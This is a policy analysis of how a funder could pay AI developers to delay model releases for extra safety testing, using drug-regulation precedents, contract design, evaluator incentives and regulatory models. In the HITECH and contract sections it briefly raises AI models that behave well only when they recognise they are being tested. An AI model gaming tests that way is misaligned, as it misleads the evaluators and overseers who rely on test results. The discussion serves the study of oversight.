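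Voucher sales put a market price on faster FDA review. Early vouchers sold for between $67.5 million and $350 million, according to RAPS's *FDA calls for end to priority review vouchers*. Prices later fell, and the nine sales with public prices from 2017 onwards were for $80 million to $130 million each, according to GAO. Prices have since recovered. BioSpace's *Denali sells FDA voucher for $195M to support neurodegenerative pipeline* put the going rate at $150 million before the latest sales. The drug company Ultragenyx sold two vouchers in 2018 for a combined $210.6 million, and in 2026 it sold one for $210 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ultragenyx Lands $210M Deal To Sell FDA Priority Review Voucher*.

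Scarcity probably explains part of the recovery. The childhood disease scheme lapsed in December 2024, and Congress did not renew it until February 2026. It now runs to September 2029, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026). If a funder issued transferable rewards to many AI developers, each reward would likewise be worth less.

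Sources disagree about whether vouchers changed what companies researched. GAO found only one relevant study for each of the three schemes, and these showed little or no effect. Pink Sheet's *Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Not Generating New Drug Trials* describes the research on childhood diseases, which found no significant change in the number of drugs entering trials after the scheme began. Yet all seven drug companies that GAO interviewed said vouchers were a factor in their decisions. Both findings could be right, since a company can welcome $100 million for a project it would have pursued anyway. The companies also have an interest in defending a scheme that benefits them.

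Many vouchers rewarded work already under way. The first six childhood disease vouchers went to drugs that companies had been developing before the scheme existed, according to RAPS. *Priority without progress*, a 2026 study of all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded by 2024, found that the FDA typically approved the drugs 8.7 years after their first approval or use in an affected country. Companies had mostly earned the vouchers by seeking American approval for old medicines. The FDA called for an end to the scheme and worried that faster reviews would pull its staff away from other public health work, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Value of Priority Review Vouchers*.

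The FDA commissioner's separate voucher scheme halted in November 2026. Barrie (2026), in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice*, reported that experts had consistently questioned how the agency chose the winners. A funder that picked AI developers case by case would face the same questions.

The voucher comes closest of the precedents to putting a price on delay. A voucher that sells for $200 million and saves four months costs its buyer about $11.5 million for each week saved. The buyer presumably expects to gain more than that, so $11.5 million is a minimum for what a week is worth. In the Anthropic example, a week of delay cost $353 million in immediate profit, about 30 times as much, so a payment would have to be much larger in AI.

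AI policy could copy the voucher without spending public money. The US government can ask for up to 30 days with certain models before release, so it could promise a shorter review of a developer's next model in return for longer testing of the current one. If the review delayed the launch, saving two weeks would be worth about $700 million at Anthropic's rate. But an FDA priority review examines the same evidence as an ordinary review sooner, whereas AI evaluators do their testing during the review. A shorter review would therefore mean less outside testing of the next model, which would probably be more capable.

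### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

A 2009 law offered American hospitals and doctors roughly $30 billion to replace paper files with electronic records. From 2011, a hospital could collect money if it used a certified system in specified ways, such as ordering medicines electronically. From 2015, the government cut its payments to hospitals that had not complied.

The HITECH Act left out psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which gave researchers a comparison group. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) used data from 2008 to 2015 to measure the yearly percentage-point rise in the share of hospitals with electronic health records.

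| | Before the payments | After the payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points a year | 14.2 points a year | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points a year | 3.3 points a year | +3.2 |
| Difference | | | +7.9 (before rounding) |

If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up adoption as much as ineligible ones did, the programme caused 7.9 of the 14.2 points, or about 56% of adoption in those years. That is high additionality compared with the tax credits described earlier. Psychiatric hospitals may have less use for such a system than general hospitals, so the comparison is imperfect. The result also reflects the threat of lower payments, so the reward alone may have had a smaller effect.

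The scheme's weak point was checking, because doctors declared for themselves that they met its conditions. In 2017 the health department's auditors estimated that the government had wrongly paid doctors $729 million, about 12% of the money Medicare had given them over three years. In the same year the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on certification. According to the Justice Department, the company programmed its software with only the 16 drug codes used in the test, so it passed without being able to handle the full list. An AI model may similarly pass a safety test by behaving well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

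Hospitals benefited from the work the government paid for, as AI developers would from extra testing. But many hospitals needed a large payment because they lacked the money for a new records system, whereas Anthropic doesn't lack cash. A hospital also adopts a records system once and keeps using it, while a funder would have to pay for testing again with each new model. Thousands of hospitals took part, so a comparison group could show the effect of the payments, but this method would reveal very little with only half a dozen leading developers.

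### Trials that companies promise to finish later

Since 1992 the FDA has approved some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. Its reward is earlier sales, which begin before it finishes the tests.

Once a drug is on sale, the company has a reason to delay further trials. Suppose it earns $10 million a week from the drug, and a trial has a 30% chance of failing and ending those sales. Each week of delay is then worth an average of $3 million to the company, not counting the cost of the trial.

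In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 approvals of this kind still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had missed their original completion date. Between 2018 and 2021, the government's health insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials. Some delays are not the firm's fault, because patients have little reason to join a trial, and perhaps receive a placebo, when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

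Even after a trial is finished, regulators may not act on it quickly. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial showed in 2019 that it did not work, but the FDA did not remove it from the market until 2023. At the end of 2022 Congress allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

Legally required children's studies have similar problems, because companies often finish them after approval. At a public hearing recorded in FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), a representative of the American Academy of Pediatrics complained that too many companies finish these studies late, ask for repeated extensions or ignore the requirement altogether.

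A developer could make a similar bargain by releasing a model on schedule and taking money to finish the tests afterwards. That would avoid the cost of delaying the release but give the developer the same reason to test slowly. If the tests had a 1 in 100 chance of forcing the model off the market, each week they were delayed would be worth about $3.5 million to the developer at Anthropic's rate of profit. A late drug trial can still protect patients, since they may take the drug for decades, but an AI test that ran six months late would often examine a model that its developer had already replaced.

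### What carries over to AI

The FDA's written request is the clearest success in these programmes. Before the work begins, it specifies what the company must do, and the company earns its reward by doing it, whatever the result. An AI funder could copy this by contract, without legal power over releases, but it would need enough expertise to write a good request. The American testing centre has evaluated dozens of models, so it could probably specify the tests, but its small staff would struggle to check the results for every developer.

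Paediatric exclusivity overpaid the makers of best-selling drugs because the reward grew with sales while the cost of the studies did not. Paying AI developers for testing time would have the opposite problem, because the cost of delaying a model grows with its sales. A fixed sum suits the cost of running tests, as the researchers proposed for children's studies, but compensation for delay has to rise with revenue. The largest payments would therefore go to the richest companies, and would draw the same complaints of a windfall even if the companies received no more than they lost.

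Vouchers show how easily firms can be rewarded for work they have already done or decided to do. AI developers test every leading model, so a payment for "safety testing" would attract claims for tests they already run. Developers would find it harder to claim for old work if the payment required specific tests they had never run.

The experience with confirmatory trials suggests that developers should finish the testing before release, or at least that the funder should hold back part of the money until it has the results. This matters more in AI than in medicine because AI models are soon replaced, which leaves little time to act if a developer breaks its promise.

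Refusals by AI developers would also be harder to deal with. The drug companies that refused mostly had little to gain, and their drugs were already on sale, so anyone with enough money could still have studied them. An AI developer that refuses still controls its unreleased model, so nobody else can test it before launch. A backup fund could pay outsiders to test the public version after launch, with its safeguards still in place. Those tests might protect later users, but they would come too late to stop the release.

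## What to pay for and how to check it

A contract for extra testing must tie payment to something both sides can measure. The funder could pay for the weeks a developer waits, the money or computing power it spends, the agreed tests it completes or the faults it finds. A profit-seeking developer will supply whichever the contract names as cheaply as it can, and any of them can increase without anyone learning more about the model.

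### Four things a contract could reward

Weeks of delay are the easiest to check, because everybody can see when a model comes out. But in the Anthropic example, the first week of tests cost the developer $10 million and was worth $20 million to it, while the next three weeks cost $30 million and were worth $30 million. A developer paid only to wait therefore has no reason to test after the first week and can leave the model idle for the other three. The public loses more than the developer, because testing for those three weeks would have raised the chance of finding a serious fault from 20% to 50%.

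Reimbursing developers for whatever they spend on testing encourages waste. The 30,000-run test described earlier costs $1.5 million or $9.6 million, depending on the token limit per run, and the more expensive version would probably reveal little more. If the contract covers costs plus a 10% fee, the developer earns $150,000 from the cheaper version and $960,000 from the more expensive one, so it has a reason to choose the latter. It can also bill for ordinary work by labeling it as testing.

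A list of completed tests is harder to inflate, but the developer can run the tests badly. Finding out what a model can do takes patient work on the instructions and tools it receives, which evaluators call elicitation. A developer could run every test on the list with little elicitation and truthfully report that it had finished them all.

Paying a developer for each fault it finds gives it reasons to save up known faults, to report one fault as several, and to report mostly trivial faults, since serious ones bring bad publicity and legal risk. A developer that carefully tests a sound model would earn nothing.

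The best basis for payment is completed tests plus a fixed wait that gives outsiders time to examine the work. The quality of the testing is still hard to measure.

### Work that nobody measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in ordinary jobs in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered workers who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task makes workers do more of it, partly by taking attention away from the others. Teachers paid for their pupils' test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

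If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

bonus = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

*B*₁ is the value of another hour of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. When measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

Suppose an hour of scripted testing is worth $1,000 to the public and an hour of open-ended searching is worth $3,000. If each extra scripted hour displaces 0.2 hours of searching, the best bonus is $400 per scripted hour. If it displaces half an hour, the formula gives −$500, so any bonus for scripted tests does harm and a flat fee is better. This displacement rate, *k*, is probably high in the weeks before a launch, when a developer can't hire additional skilled testers. The result assumes that the developer would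 do some of both kinds of testing without a bonus, as leading developers do.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. The developer could complete the scripted list, and outside evaluators on a flat fee could do the searching. The evaluators would still need the developer's cooperation, so the contract would have to specify their access and how quickly the developer must answer their questions.

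### Paying for bad news as well as good

The developer should receive the same payment whether the tests go well or badly, as drug companies did under paediatric exclusivity. If a funder paid $100 million only for a clean result, a developer whose staff noticed something odd would lose the money by proving it was a real fault, so the most profitable choice would be to stop looking. The developer would also prefer weak tests, and would have less reason to care whether its model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

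*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* makes a theoretical case for paying by results. It finds that subsidies for developers certified to reach a set level of safety, or penalties for missing it, can improve safety much more cheaply than discounts on safety research. But this result assumes an auditor who can judge how safe a system will be. Real evaluators cannot certify that a model has no rare and serious fault, though they can judge some narrow properties, such as resistance to a known jailbreak, and a prize might suit those. A contract can pay for the tests regardless of the results and separately require the developer to disclose any serious fault to the evaluator before release.

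### A worked contract

Suppose four extra weeks would cost a developer $340 million, the low estimate in the Anthropic example. A funder offers $400 million on these invented terms:

1. Before the model is finished, both sides sign a plan that sets the developer's baseline, the extra tests, the number of runs and the hours of skilled work. An independent evaluator decides how to use a quarter of those hours after seeing the first results.
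2. The four weeks start when the developer has finished its baseline testing and hands over the version it intends to release. It may fix faults, but the fixed version must go through the main tests again.
3. The first payment is $200 million, in instalments of $50 million at the end of each week that the model stays unreleased.
4. The other $200 million is a holdback. A third party holds the money and releases it when the evaluator reports that the developer has completed the plan, whatever the tests found.
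5. For two years, the funder can claw back the full $400 million if it proves that the developer falsified its records.

The instalments prevent the developer from taking the money and releasing early. If it received the first $200 million on day one, it could launch at once and give up the $200 million holdback to avoid the $340 million cost of waiting. With instalments, the money still to come always exceeds the remaining cost of waiting.

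The holdback discourages skimping on the tests. Suppose the developer could gain *g* = $60 million by skipping most of the tests and using the chips and staff elsewhere, and the evaluator would notice with probability *d*. If the developer loses only the holdback *H* when the evaluator notices, skimping doesn't pay as long as

*H* > *g* ÷ *d*

If the evaluator misses the cheating, the clawback gives the funder another chance. Assume there is a 20% chance that evidence emerges within two years, perhaps from a whistleblower, and that the funder then recovers half of the $400 million after a legal fight. That is worth $40 million on average, and the condition becomes

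*H* > (*g* − (1 − *d*) × $40 million) ÷ *d*

| Chance that the evaluator notices | Holdback needed without a clawback | Holdback needed with a clawback |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $67 million | $62 million |
| 50% | $120 million | $80 million |
| 30% | $200 million | $107 million |
| 20% | $300 million | $140 million |
| 10% | $600 million | $240 million |

Without a clawback, the contract's $200 million holdback deters cheating if the evaluator has at least a 30% chance of detecting it. A clawback lowers that threshold to 12.5%. If the chance of detection is only 10% and there is no clawback, the holdback needed to deter cheating is larger than the whole contract.

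An evaluator with full records can have a high chance of catching invented results. If the developer faked 1% of the runs, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Careless work is harder to catch, because a developer that ran every test with poor elicitation would still have complete records. The evaluator would have to repeat some tests with more effort and compare the results.

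Holding back $200 million for three months also costs an honest developer money. If the evaluator has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that the work is incomplete, the developer loses $10 million on average. The delay costs another $5 million at 10% a year. The developer's minimum acceptable payment therefore rises from $340 million to about $355 million. Anthropic could easily wait for the money, but a small developer might not be able to, and would need larger instalments.

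### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

OpenAI's best-known promise of resources for safety shows what can happen without such terms. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that. According to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, the team got 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

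The promise was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. If the team got 1% to 2% in the first year, that would be 5% to 10% of what it was due on the first reading and 20% to 40% on the second. On the third, OpenAI would have been on schedule when it disbanded the team.

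OpenAI later broadened the promise. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing for "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That category could include far more than one team's research.

No funder paid for the 2023 promise, but one who had paid in advance would have struggled to prove a breach. A contract could instead set an amount of computing for each quarter, measured in work done so that an old chip counts for less than a new one, and the funder would pay at the end of the quarter for what was delivered. Under the middle reading, the funder would have paid only 20% to 40% of the first year's money and would have seen the shortfall within three months.

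Payment on delivery might also have helped the team inside the company. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and Kahn's anonymous sources said that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power. The sources also said that only Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who helped lead the team, had enough influence to argue for its share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Outside money that arrived only if the team got its chips would have given the other members a stronger argument. But the promise also covered long-term research, and delivering chips does not guarantee that anyone uses them well.

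### Auctions and menus of contracts

The worked contract assumes the funder knows the developer's costs, which it usually won't. An auction can reveal them. Each developer states the lowest price it would accept for four extra weeks of testing, and the funder pays the lowest bidder the second-lowest price. William Vickrey analysed auctions of this type in 1961.

Suppose three developers have minimum acceptable payments of $250 million, $340 million and $2.6 billion. If all of them bid truthfully, the first wins and receives $340 million, the second-lowest bid. It can't gain by exaggerating, because its own bid affects only whether it wins. If it bid $400 million, it would lose the contract and the $90 million profit. The second developer wouldn't gain by bidding $200 million either, since it would receive $250 million for a delay that costs it $340 million.

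This works badly with few bidders. If the $340 million developer doesn't bid, the winner receives $2.6 billion for a delay that costs it $250 million. If the funder sets a maximum price of $1 billion, it still overpays by $750 million. More generally, if developers' costs are spread evenly between zero and $1 billion, the winner's average profit is $1 billion ÷ (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of bidders. That is $333 million with two bidders, $143 million with six and $48 million with twenty.

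Leading developers are also rivals, so each benefits when a competitor wins the auction and has to wait. This gives them a reason to bid high and lose. The auction also has the same weakness as a uniform offer, since it picks whoever loses least by waiting. If the funder wants every leading developer to wait, they can't lose the auction and so have no need to bid low.

The funder could instead offer a menu of contracts and infer each developer's cost of delay from its choice. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed much of the theory of such menus for government purchasing. Suppose a week's delay costs one developer $85 million and another $350 million, and the funder doesn't know which is which. It offers both developers a choice between $350 million for one week and slightly more than $605 million for four weeks.

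| | Profit from one week | Profit from four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that loses $85 million a week | $265 million | Just over $265 million |
| Developer that loses $350 million a week | $0 | −$795 million |

Each developer picks the contract meant for it. The funder pays about $955 million for five weeks in total, compared with $690 million if it had known both developers' costs. The extra $265 million is what the low-cost developer could have earned by pretending to have high costs. Each further week the funder buys from the high-cost developer adds another $265 million to the low-cost developer's payment, bringing the total cost of that week to $615 million. The funder may do better by leaving the high-cost developer out, even though that company may have the strongest model.

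A menu of contracts works less well when the funder expects to buy again. A developer that reveals low costs this year can expect a worse offer next year, so it may pick the one-week contract to hide its low costs. The funder also needs to know roughly what costs are possible to write the menu, and it has only a handful of developers to learn from.

### Paying the evaluators

The worked contract depends on the evaluator's report, so how the evaluator is paid matters. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many evaluators are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

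In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace its own, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with leading developers and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

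Independent funding would not by itself make evaluators work hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market in which AI companies must submit to private regulators paid by the government. Each regulator chooses to be careful, which is costly, or careless, which catches nobody. Companies see this choice before they decide whether to develop safely.

The model compares two payments. A bounty pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A withdrawable fee goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator fails to catch an unsafe company. The table uses the paper's example, in which being careful costs 1, the payment is 1.2, and a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time.

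| How companies behave | Careful, bounty | Careless, bounty | Careful, withdrawable fee | Careless, withdrawable fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies that can see how closely somebody is checking will adjust to it. With a bounty, a careful regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy whoever did best. In the bounty market, regulators stopped investing in good checks, and companies then behaved as if there were no regulators.

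The withdrawable fee pays regulators for deterring unsafe work as well as for catching it. It has to exceed the cost of being careful divided by (1 − *p*²), where *p* is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company. If being careful costs 1, the fee must exceed 1 when *p* is zero and 1.33 when *p* is a half. In the simulation, this fee made many regulators careful, but not all. Once companies are always safe, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one (first row), so standards can slip until companies notice.

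Bounties for individual faults, like those Rehse and Valet suggested for red-teaming, could have the same weakness if they were the testers' only income. A flat fee, with part of it held back, fits the model's conclusions better. The evaluator would lose the held-back part if it skipped agreed checks or missed something that the records plainly showed. A favourable report would earn no more than an unfavourable one.

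Bova and colleagues accept that the government would still need its own strong monitoring to catch evaluators' mistakes. Their model also leaves out false accusations. An evaluator that feared losing its fee might report every doubtful case as a failure, which would cost honest developers their holdbacks. The model also doesn't cover evaluators such as METR, which accepts no payment from developers and has mainly its reputation to lose.

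### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in the developer's offices can see the test records, the computing logs and the people who did the work. In the worked contract, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% would cut the holdback needed from $240 million to $80 million. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to what its own risk assessment staff have. In November OpenAI agreed to narrower terms with its four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research.

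| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the staff in advance, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
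| Publishing | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French report. The sources for OpenAI are Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

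Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", and critics say OpenAI's terms fall short of that. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

The largest gap for a funder is that, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator under a testing contract would have to check this by confirming which version the developer tested, how many runs it completed and whether it dropped any unfavorable results.

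Evaluators also need enough time. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and another outside researcher investigated at OpenAI for only six days in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. With so little time for checks, a developer could have a high chance of getting away with skimping on tests.

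A developer that controls publication could defeat the purpose of the holdback. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators then became more open, though new evaluators still need its approval to publish. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. A testing contract could avoid most of this dispute by requiring a complete, confidential report for the funder and a public version with trade secrets removed.

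An evaluator can also be too close to the company. Koivula and Tlaie note that some evaluators come from AI companies and still own shares in them, and others may later take jobs there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned it down. If the funder chose the evaluator and barred it from working for the developer for a few years afterwards, both problems would shrink. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

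### When payment weakens other motives

Paying people for something they already do for other reasons can make them do less of it. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, probably because parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy. Lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

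Offers of money can have the same effect. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, about 25% said yes.

These studies concern individuals, and a company with shareholders doesn't have a sense of civic duty to lose in the same way. Hospitals adopted electronic records much faster when the government paid them. But people run companies, and rewards can change how staff behave. *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce, 2016) examined an attendance award at one of five industrial laundries. Some workers gamed the rules. Those who had already been punctual or highly productive became 6% to 8% less productive when others were rewarded for things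 these workers already did.

Safety staff at an AI company might react similarly if the company were paid to test, though there is no direct evidence of this. The effect on reputation is easier to predict. When Anthropic delays a model without payment, recruits and customers can take the delay as a sign of caution, but a paid delay is a much weaker sign. If an unpaid delay is worth $100 million to a developer in reputation and payment removes that benefit, the minimum payment the developer would accept rises by $100 million. Developers that once delayed without payment might also start to wait for an offer, and the Israeli result suggests that they might not return to unpaid delays after a trial programme ends.

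One experiment suggests a way to keep payment from discouraging voluntary effort. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered people in Sweden a small payment to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when paid, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. Men's answers did not differ significantly. A developer could likewise be allowed to send its payment to a fund for outside testers. Few shareholders would approve of giving away $400 million, but a developer might agree to give away the smaller sums that cover tests and access, and could still present the extra testing as its own choice.

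## Paying compared with requiring

A developer can turn down every contract described above and release its model on schedule. A government can put pressure on a developer that refuses by requiring tests by law, taxing the harm that officials expect from a model, or letting the courts make the developer pay for harm it has done. Whether any of these is better than a payment depends on how much testing it produces, what it costs the public, how much officials must know to run it, and whether a legislature would pass it.

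### Testing followed by approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, follow one developer through two periods. In the first, it can sell its product to everybody or only to a small group of test users, and the test may reveal how harmful the product is. In the second, it sells to everybody or withdraws the product. Each user does a little harm to everyone, for instance by spreading false information. Without rules, the developer releases at once if

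*u* ≥ *χ* × *D*

whereas immediate release is good for society only if

*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *S*

Here *u* is the product's value to each user and *N* is the number of people. *D* is the harm the developer expects each user to do to each person, and *S* is society's estimate of that harm. *χ* is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm as one household would, and 0 if it doesn't suffer. The developer ignores almost everyone else's losses, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than society. It therefore skips tests that society would want.

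To compare the rules, suppose a million people would each gain $100 per period from a product. There is a 10% chance that the product is harmful, in which case each user does $3,000 of harm, spread across the population. A test on 10,000 users would show whether it is harmful. The expected harm is $300 per user, so society loses $200 on average for each person who uses the product before the result is known, but the developer bears none of the harm.

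| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | −$200 million | −$200 million | −$400 million |
| Compulsory test, no power to stop a release | −$2 million | −$200 million | −$202 million |
| Approval needed only in the second period | −$200 million | +$90 million | −$110 million |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compulsory test, then approval | −$2 million | +$90 million | +$88 million |

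Approval alone comes too late, because by then a million people have used the product for a whole period. A regulator who could only approve or refuse at the start would refuse, and society would lose a product that has a 90% chance of being harmless. Testing alone also fails, because the developer would sell the product even after learning it was harmful. Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining testing with approval gives the best possible outcome in their model.

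Liability works if the developer agrees with society about the risk. But a developer that puts the chance of harm below 3.3% expects to pay less than $100 per user in damages, so it sells to everybody and society again loses $110 million. Limited liability makes this worse. A developer that can't pay more than its $100 million of sales expects to pay only $10 million, even if it agrees that the risk is 10%, although a harmful product would do $3 billion of damage in each period.

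An optimistic developer expects a test to bring good news, so it tends to test on more people than society would like. A tax on expected harm can correct for this only if officials know how optimistic the developer is, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Compulsory testing avoids this problem because it works whatever the developer believes.

Guerreiro and colleagues note that a large enough subsidy for running the right test would work as well as the rule. In the example, the developer would want at least $99 million to cover the sales it gives up during the test. If the regulator could still block the product afterwards, that payment would leave society $198 million better off. Without that power, taxpayers would also have to pay the developer $100 million not to sell the product in the 10% of cases where the test showed it would do $3 billion of damage.

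The case for testing plus approval is stronger in later versions of the paper. In an earlier version, revised in September 2024, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) warned that the combination "doesn't guarantee efficient use of resources", because the developer also chose how novel its algorithm would be and might choose badly. The 2025 and 2026 versions start with an algorithm that the developer has already designed. Their more favourable result therefore applies to testing and releasing a finished product, and leaves open how ambitious the next one should be.

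The model also treats society's estimate of the risk as correct. If the true chance of harm in the example were 1%, immediate release would be right, and a compulsory test would cost society about $69 million in lost benefits. The model includes only one developer, so it leaves out any race between developers. Its test consists of selling to a few users, whereas pre-release testing happens before there are any users. If a release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes an AI system's weights, a limited sale has no value in the model, and the regulator should either permit or forbid the release.

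More than 50 financial regulators have adopted limited trials of this kind since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced its scheme in 2015. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the first release of its Mythos model to learn about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as an example of their idea, though no law required the restriction and nobody paid Anthropic for it.

### Who pays for safety training

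*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines more ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. It considers a company that supplies a model to several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money and reputation, but the supplier bears none of the loss directly. The supplier still has a reason to pay for safety training because it can charge more for a safer model, but it must bargain over the price and keeps only part of the gain.

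If the firms pay a fixed subscription and also do some safety training themselves, the supplier collects only a fraction of the safety data that would be best for the industry as a whole:

*φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*))

*φ* is the supplier's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and *ρ* measures how well its data carry over to the firms' own tasks. If both are 0.5, the fraction is a quarter. A subsidy that covered half the supplier's costs would raise it to the best level.

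Subsidising the supplier would not make the firms' products safer in this situation, because the firms add their own training until the product is as safe as they want it to be. When the supplier does more, they do less, so the subsidy only makes the same level of safety cheaper to reach. Subsidising the supplier makes products safer only once the firms have stopped adding training. Until then, the money would have to go to the firms to raise safety. A funder who pays an AI developer for safety work could have the same problem if business customers respond by testing less.

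In Tsoy's comparison of policies, subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they need public money. The government could recover part of that money by taxing the companies that gain from the safer model. Audits and fines raise safety investment without public money, but they cut profits, which could slow the spread of AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

These results assume perfect enforcement and an audit whose cost to the regulator is fixed. The American testing centre, with its small staff, is far from meeting those conditions. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive out the others. Most importantly, the model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only errors that become rarer with more training data. It is useful for working out who should pay for everyday safety, but it can't show whether a subsidy or a rule would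 do more to prevent a disaster.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, they would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess a new model's risks before they trained it, used it internally or released it, and would disclose serious incidents.
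- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators inside the companies would have access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
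- The authorities could stop a developer from training or deploying a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

None of the five involves paying developers. Amodei argues that rules should be compulsory because one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026, in Greek). He also wants existing liability to continue alongside the new rules, so a careless developer could lose a lawsuit even if it had obeyed them.

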